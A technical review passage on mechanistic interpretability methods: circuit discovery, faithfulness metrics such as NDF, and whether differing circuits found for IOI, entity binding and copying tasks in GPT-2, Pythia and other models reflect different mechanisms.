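*P*, *L* and *R* are the clauses indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. *N* is a bell curve centred on *P*, with a width that depends on the position, because the positional signal spreads to neighbouring clauses. The lexical and reflexive weights vary with the clause they indicate. The table gives the similarity between the predictions and the answers of Gemma-2-2B on a task with three items per clause, where 1 is a perfect match:

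| Prediction | Answer first in clause | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, spread over nearby clauses | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All clauses equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

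Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that average similarity rises from 0.44 with exact position to 0.95 with all three mechanisms. More than half of that rise comes from letting the positional signal spread. The better evidence for the other two mechanisms is that removing the reflexive one does the most harm when the answer comes first in its clause, and removing the lexical one does the most harm when the answer comes last. The similarity scores are based on probabilities averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of *P*, *L* and *R*, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that the formula predicts single prompts equally well.

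Unlike P and Q in the example with two name orders, the mechanisms in this task act together on the same prompt, and only their relative influence changes. A circuit containing all three could be faithful at every position in the list, and sorting the prompts into groups would not fully separate the mechanisms. The interchange interventions could separate them by making them compete.

Among the circuits that Rai and colleagues found for different positions in Qwen, those for the first and eighth objects overlapped least, at 0.41, while those for neighbouring positions had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76. The findings above do not easily explain this, because if position controls retrieval at both ends of a list, the circuits for the two ends might be expected to be similar. Rai and colleagues used shorter lists, which should make the positional mechanism more reliable in the middle but would not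 make the two ends less alike. The model may use different edges to carry early and late positions to the same kind of lookup.

Addition may involve many more mechanisms. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general procedure. If so, the addition circuit that scored 0.92 in the mixture test may itself have combined several mechanisms.

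## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Searches on different prompts usually return different circuits. The network may have computed the answers in different ways, or it may contain several connections that do the same job, with each search keeping different ones. It is hard to tell these two cases apart from a list of edges alone.

### Tracing a single run

Franco and colleagues find a circuit for one prompt by working out why each attention head attended where it did. Before the softmax, the score that a head gives to a pair of positions is

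*A*(*d*, *s*) = *x*(*d*)ᵀ Ω *x*(*s*).

Here *x*(*d*) is the residual stream at the attending position, *x*(*s*) is the residual stream at the position it attends to, and Ω is a matrix belonging to the head. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, splits Ω into pairs of directions *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ with strengths σₖ:

*A*(*d*, *s*) = Σₖ σₖ × (*x*(*d*) · *u*ₖ) × (*v*ₖ · *x*(*s*)).

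The residual stream is itself a sum of what earlier components wrote, so the score splits further, into what each component wrote along each direction. Franco and colleagues call one of these contributions a signal. They trace a circuit as follows:

1. Start with the components that directly affect the logit of the correct name.
2. For each head among them, estimate how much every signal contributed to its attention weight.
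3. Remove signals from the calculation, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote those signals.

A trace of GPT-2 small on an IOI prompt has 85 components and 154 edges on average. The researchers traced prompts in both name orders and 15 wordings, measured how many signals each pair of traces shared, and grouped the most similar traces together. GPT-2 small's traces split cleanly by name order into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear subgroups for wording. Pythia-160M's traces formed many smaller groups that followed the wording.

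In GPT-2 small, the two groups share many signals, but name mover head 9 in layer 9 receives very different signals in each group. For a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that the researchers' labelling system describes as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same feature at the final word, which leads the name mover to attend to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt the correct name comes first, so this feature cannot identify it. The name mover relies instead on more general cues, such as tokens that complete a sequence or repeat an earlier structure.

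Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the groups don't cover its mistakes. A language model wrote and judged the labels, and only 63% of GPT-2 small's signals passed a statistical test for having a meaningful label. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, so two signals that look unrelated could come from the same earlier step.

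Even if the labels are right, whether they describe one mechanism or two depends on how detailed the description is. "Find the name that occurs once and copy it" fits both groups, but "find the second item of the pair" fits only one. The method doesn't define how much signals must differ to count as different mechanisms. When the researchers traced IOI prompts in four languages in the multilingual model mGPT, the traces grouped first by name order and then by language, and more closely related languages tended to have more similar traces.

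### A circuit for one question

Wu and Barez also want a circuit for a single input, but they search for one that reproduces the model's output. Existing methods did poorly on exam-style multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. On astronomy questions, the standard search needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the model's total, before its circuits did better than randomly chosen ones. Wu and Barez noticed that when a search on a prompt failed, a search on a paraphrase sometimes found a circuit that worked well for the original. Their Best-of-N method therefore generates several candidate circuits and keeps the one that works best on the original.

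To compare candidates, they introduced Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF). With *q* for the original query, *q*′ for a corrupted version that lacks the key information, and *L* for the measure of performance,

NDF(*C*) = 1 − min(|*L*(*M*(*q*)) − *L*(*C*(*q*))| / |*L*(*M*(*q*)) − *L*(*M*(*q*′))|, 1).

NDF is closely related to the normalised faithfulness *f* that researchers usually report for whole datasets. When *f* is calculated on one query, with the corrupted run as its baseline, NDF = 1 − min(|1 − *f*|, 1). A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model. Circuits that overshoot or fall short by the same amount get the same score, and any circuit with *f* ≤ 0 or *f* ≥ 2 scores 0.

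Wu and Barez give three examples from MMLU marketing questions. Performance is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

| | Model, original query | Model, corrupted query | Circuit | *f* | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Query 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Query 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

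On Query 2, the model did better after losing the key information, so a circuit that did worse than the model got an *f* above 1. NDF treats that circuit's result as an ordinary shortfall. It suits single inputs because a small denominator can't produce an enormous score, and errors on different queries can't cancel when researchers average it. But it still depends on the denominator, so the circuits for Queries 1 and 3 both score zero even though one is off by 0.14 and the other by 1.09.

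On MMLU, the Best-of-N circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges (roughly 5,000 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) recovered about 60% of its performance. But that 60% is an average over questions, so someone who wants to know why the model answered a particular question as it did needs the circuit's score on that question.

Even a perfect score would not show that the model used the circuit's edges. Best-of-N selects a circuit for matching one output, and a coincidental match becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. If circuits from several paraphrases match equally well, the choice between them is arbitrary, and the edges they don't share are weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

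### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, examined how arbitrary such choices can be. In their task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. The rule for finding the answer is the same in all five conditions. Four of them each use words from a single frequency band, ranging from rarer to more common in the model's training text, and the fifth draws from all the bands according to frequency.

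They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their main method, ACDC, removes an edge if ablating it changes the output by less than a threshold. They ran three searches per condition, each on freshly drawn words, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialised because, in all five models, circuits from the same band shared more edges than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. But the differences between bands were small. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Most of the variation appeared even when the researchers repeated the search in the same band, and only 21% to 27% of that model's edges turned up in all three searches. Circuits from repeated searches still worked almost equally well on each other's prompts.

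The edges common to all five conditions were not enough to do the task. In the largest model, they recovered 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit can therefore make a shared mechanism look much smaller than it is. If the network has two routes for one step, and some searches keep only the first while others keep only the second, neither route will appear in every circuit.

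Makou and colleagues also added edges from one band's circuit to the common edges. In the largest model, this raised accuracy nearly as much on the other conditions (73.3 points) as on that band (75.6 points). They describe the added edges as those found in only one condition, but the gains equal the accuracy gap between the common edges and the full circuits, so they probably added every edge that wasn't common.

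The remaining advantage for a circuit's own band was 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation, because it nearly disappeared under zero ablation. That is weak evidence in the larger models, because zero ablation left them close to chance. Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant, but in the three largest models it was 5 to 7 points, larger than under resampling, so a small specialised contribution remains possible. The test also had limited power. Depending on the model, an advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

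### Swapping internal values

Comparing edges and accuracy does not directly test whether the network represents the information in the same way, so Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the final position of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another. They counted the swap as successful if the model then produced the first prompt's target. In the four larger models, swaps at the layer where they worked best succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

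The swaps give only limited evidence about how the model finds the answer, because of the layers where they worked. They never worked in the first three layers and worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then, the vector may already contain the target word, in which case moving it to another run would change the answer even if the two bands had used different mechanisms to find that word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this problem in their entity binding experiments by intervening before retrieval.

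The transfer results are stronger evidence of a shared mechanism if the method can detect separate ones. Makou and colleagues tested this by training ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicates whether the model should copy a word from the prompt, as in the main task, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while disabling MLP blocks did the reverse.

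The researchers then ran the same circuit search on those six models:

| | Same rule, repeated searches | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy on the other circuit's prompts | Almost unchanged | 0.577 |

Accuracy here means ranking the right rule's answer above the other rule's, so guessing would give about 0.5. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other rule at all. The method can therefore detect a difference as large as the one between copying with attention heads and looking up an answer in MLP blocks. The control does not test whether the method can separate two mechanisms within the same heads, which would be harder.

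A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits from different frequency bands transferred well, and the edges that most conditions shared recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Circuits did significantly better on their own band in only one of the five models, where the difference was 1.9 points.

Circuits that perform equally well on average can differ on individual prompts. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits for the copying task were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Pairs from different bands agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same band, so the differences are not evidence of specialisation. If Makou and colleagues are right that these circuits share a mechanism, two circuits with the same mechanism can give different results on more than a fifth of prompts.

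### Keeping every edge of a selected node

Makou and colleagues would have missed much of this if they had tested circuits more leniently, as many studies do. Those studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected.

Restoring every outgoing edge raised accuracy for the edges common to all five conditions by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest, from roughly 12% to 97%. A set of edges that fails almost completely by itself can therefore look like a nearly perfect circuit. This lenient test also makes comparisons between circuits less informative. If two circuits contain the same heads but different edges, restoring every outgoing edge can make them identical, and the test will then show perfect transfer between them.

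### Nearly separate circuits for IOI

Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for circuits with little in common. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty on the edges it contained:

overlap penalty = (1/|*E*|) × Σ σ(*l*ₑ), summed over the edges *e* in the earlier circuit.

*E* is the set of all edges in the network, and σ(*l*ₑ) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the new search favours edge *e*. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, that both chose the correct name on every prompt. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. They call this close to chance, though two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

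They conclude that several different mechanisms for IOI are active in the model's normal operation. Another of their results counts against this. When they removed circuit A from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 93% of circuit B's edges were still in place. If B were a working alternative in the intact network, we would expect it to keep producing the answer. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or B works only when the search has set the other edges to zero.

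Circuits from repeated searches are also more alike than they appear. In 20 runs without the overlap penalty, 6,560 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in every circuit. That is a very strict test, because an edge with an 80% chance of selection in each run would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20. If the searches had chosen edges independently and at random, they would have used about 15,000 different edges in total, and almost certainly no edge would have been common to all 20 circuits. Chen and colleagues also found that intersecting their circuits down to 11 edges still left an accuracy of over 90%, which would be hard to explain if the circuits had no common core.

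From those 11 edges, they extracted their three-edge circuit for IOI, which runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. The circuit supplies the content that the head copies but nothing to guide its attention, so with everything else set to zero, the head should attend equally to every token. Wang and colleagues identified this head as a negative name mover, which normally lowers the correct name's logit. The wrong name occurs twice in an IOI prompt, so with equal attention the head would lower that name's logit more, leaving the correct name with the higher logit. If this explanation is right, the circuit gets the answer by a method that the intact network does not use.

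Circuits also vary more when the target is looser. With a search method called Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.064 when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word. Many sets of edges can favour "Mary" over "John", but fewer can also reproduce the model's other predictions.

### Overlap depends on the unit

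The results change again when researchers describe circuits by something other than edges. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models. Each example's circuit contained the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They then measured how much of a typical example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit:

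reuse = (1/*n*) × Σ |*S* ∩ *Cᵢ*| / |*Cᵢ*|,

where *S* is the task's circuit and *Cᵢ* is the circuit for example *i*.

| Unit | Median reuse, first scoring method (EAP-IG) | Median reuse, second scoring method (RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Finding similar components across a task's examples is not enough to conclude that a model handles them all alike, and finding different neurons is not enough to conclude that it handles each one differently. The components were consistent partly because many of them are useful across tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit.

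The neurons were much more specific, since ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's. But two prompts may activate different neurons because they contain different words, even if the model follows the same procedure for both.

The scoring method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. Component circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The amount of overlap is therefore poor evidence of whether two circuits share a mechanism.

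### Evidence for a real difference

Researchers need tests for which shared and separate mechanisms make different predictions. Three of the procedures used in these studies do this:

| Test | One shared mechanism | Separate mechanisms | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer in both directions | Each circuit works on the other group's prompts | Each circuit fails on the other group's prompts | A circuit may fail because the search left out part of a shared mechanism |
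| Interchange of internal values | A value from the other group has the same effect as one from the same group | The value changes the answer in a different, predictable way, or has no effect | The value may already contain the answer |
| Repeated extraction | Circuits differ as much within a group as between groups | The same differences between groups recur in every search | The search may make the same mistake every time |

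A positive control shows whether the tests would have found a difference if there had been one, which matters most when they find none. Researchers also need a negative control to interpret any difference the tests do find. If circuits for rare and common words had failed to transfer, researchers would have reason to doubt that a failure between other groups reflected a real difference.

The transfer test should ablate edges, count overshoots as errors, and compare the circuit with the model on each prompt before averaging. If a circuit fails, researchers should check whether adding a few edges fixes it.

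Whether two mechanisms count as different still depends on how detailed the description is. In the two-rule experiment, copying and table lookup are different mechanisms under almost any description, while two ways of marking the same name for the same head differ only under a fairly detailed one. Researchers have to state which difference they mean before they can choose a value to swap or predict what the swap will do.

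### The two IOI name orders

The split between ABBA and BABA prompts in GPT-2 small reappeared when Franco and colleagues traced every prompt separately, so it is unlikely to be an accident of which edges a search kept. In the copying task, by contrast, only 1% to 2% of the edges specific to one band appeared in all three searches. But Pythia-160M's groups followed small changes in wording, which suggests that not every stable group should be counted as a mechanism.

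The transfer results are weaker evidence that the mechanisms differ. Rai and colleagues found that only the BABA circuit transferred in GPT-2 small, and that the ABBA circuit scored 0.59 even on its own prompts, so it was an incomplete account of how the model handles either order.

Searching each order separately can also find circuits that don't check which name is repeated. In an ABBA prompt, the answer is always the first name, so a circuit could get every answer right by copying that name. When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges of their smallest circuit, they found good circuits for ABBA and BABA separately, but none that got more than 80% of mixed IOI prompts right. They conclude that the three edges are not essential, but the separate circuits may have used a shortcut that fails when the orders are mixed.

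Makou and colleagues point out that the tracing study did not test transfer or functional equivalence. An interchange experiment could address this by taking the signal at the final word that guides the name mover on a BABA prompt and inserting it into a run on an ABBA prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John bought flowers for". If the signal means "attend to the second item of the pair", the head should now attend to "John", and the model may give the wrong answer. If it means "attend to the name that was not repeated", the head should still attend to "Mary". A signal from another ABBA prompt would serve as a comparison.

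So far, there is good evidence that the name mover receives different signals in the two orders, but it is less certain whether those signals belong to different procedures for finding the answer.

### Failed transfers within a task

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, and in 86 of them transfer worked in only one direction. Makou and colleagues found the same pattern in their copying task. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of prompts with common words right, while circuits for common words got 71.7% of prompts with rarer words right. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words and some additional ones. Size cannot directly explain the results of Rai and colleagues, because all the circuits they compared in a given model had the same number of edges.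 But that fixed limit may have left part of a shared mechanism out of some circuits. One-way failures are therefore weak evidence of a second mechanism.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better candidates for different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues also have rough controls for them. Transfer failed between unrelated tasks and succeeded in both directions for every pair of sequence completion variants, so the test can give either result.

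The main missing evidence is from repeated circuit extraction. To show that a pair's failure does not depend on one unlucky search, researchers would have to find several circuits for each variant, make them large enough to reproduce the model's behavior on that variant's prompts, and check that they still fail on the other variant's prompts. Three of the seven pairs compare different positions in an entity binding list. For these pairs, there is some independent evidence of different mechanisms, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in interchange experiments that the mixture of mechanisms changes with position. Their results do not show that this change explains these particular failures.

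Another three pairs compare ordinary names with labels such as "Person X" in IOI, and the failure occurred in all three models. That makes a chance result less likely, but a model might still choose between two people in the same way in both formats and use different edges for reading and writing letters than for names. To test this, researchers could take the signal that steers the name movers away from the repeated person in a "Person X" prompt and insert it into a prompt with ordinary names. If it redirects attention as effectively as a signal from another ordinary-name prompt, the two formats probably share the step that chooses the person, even though their circuits do not transfer.
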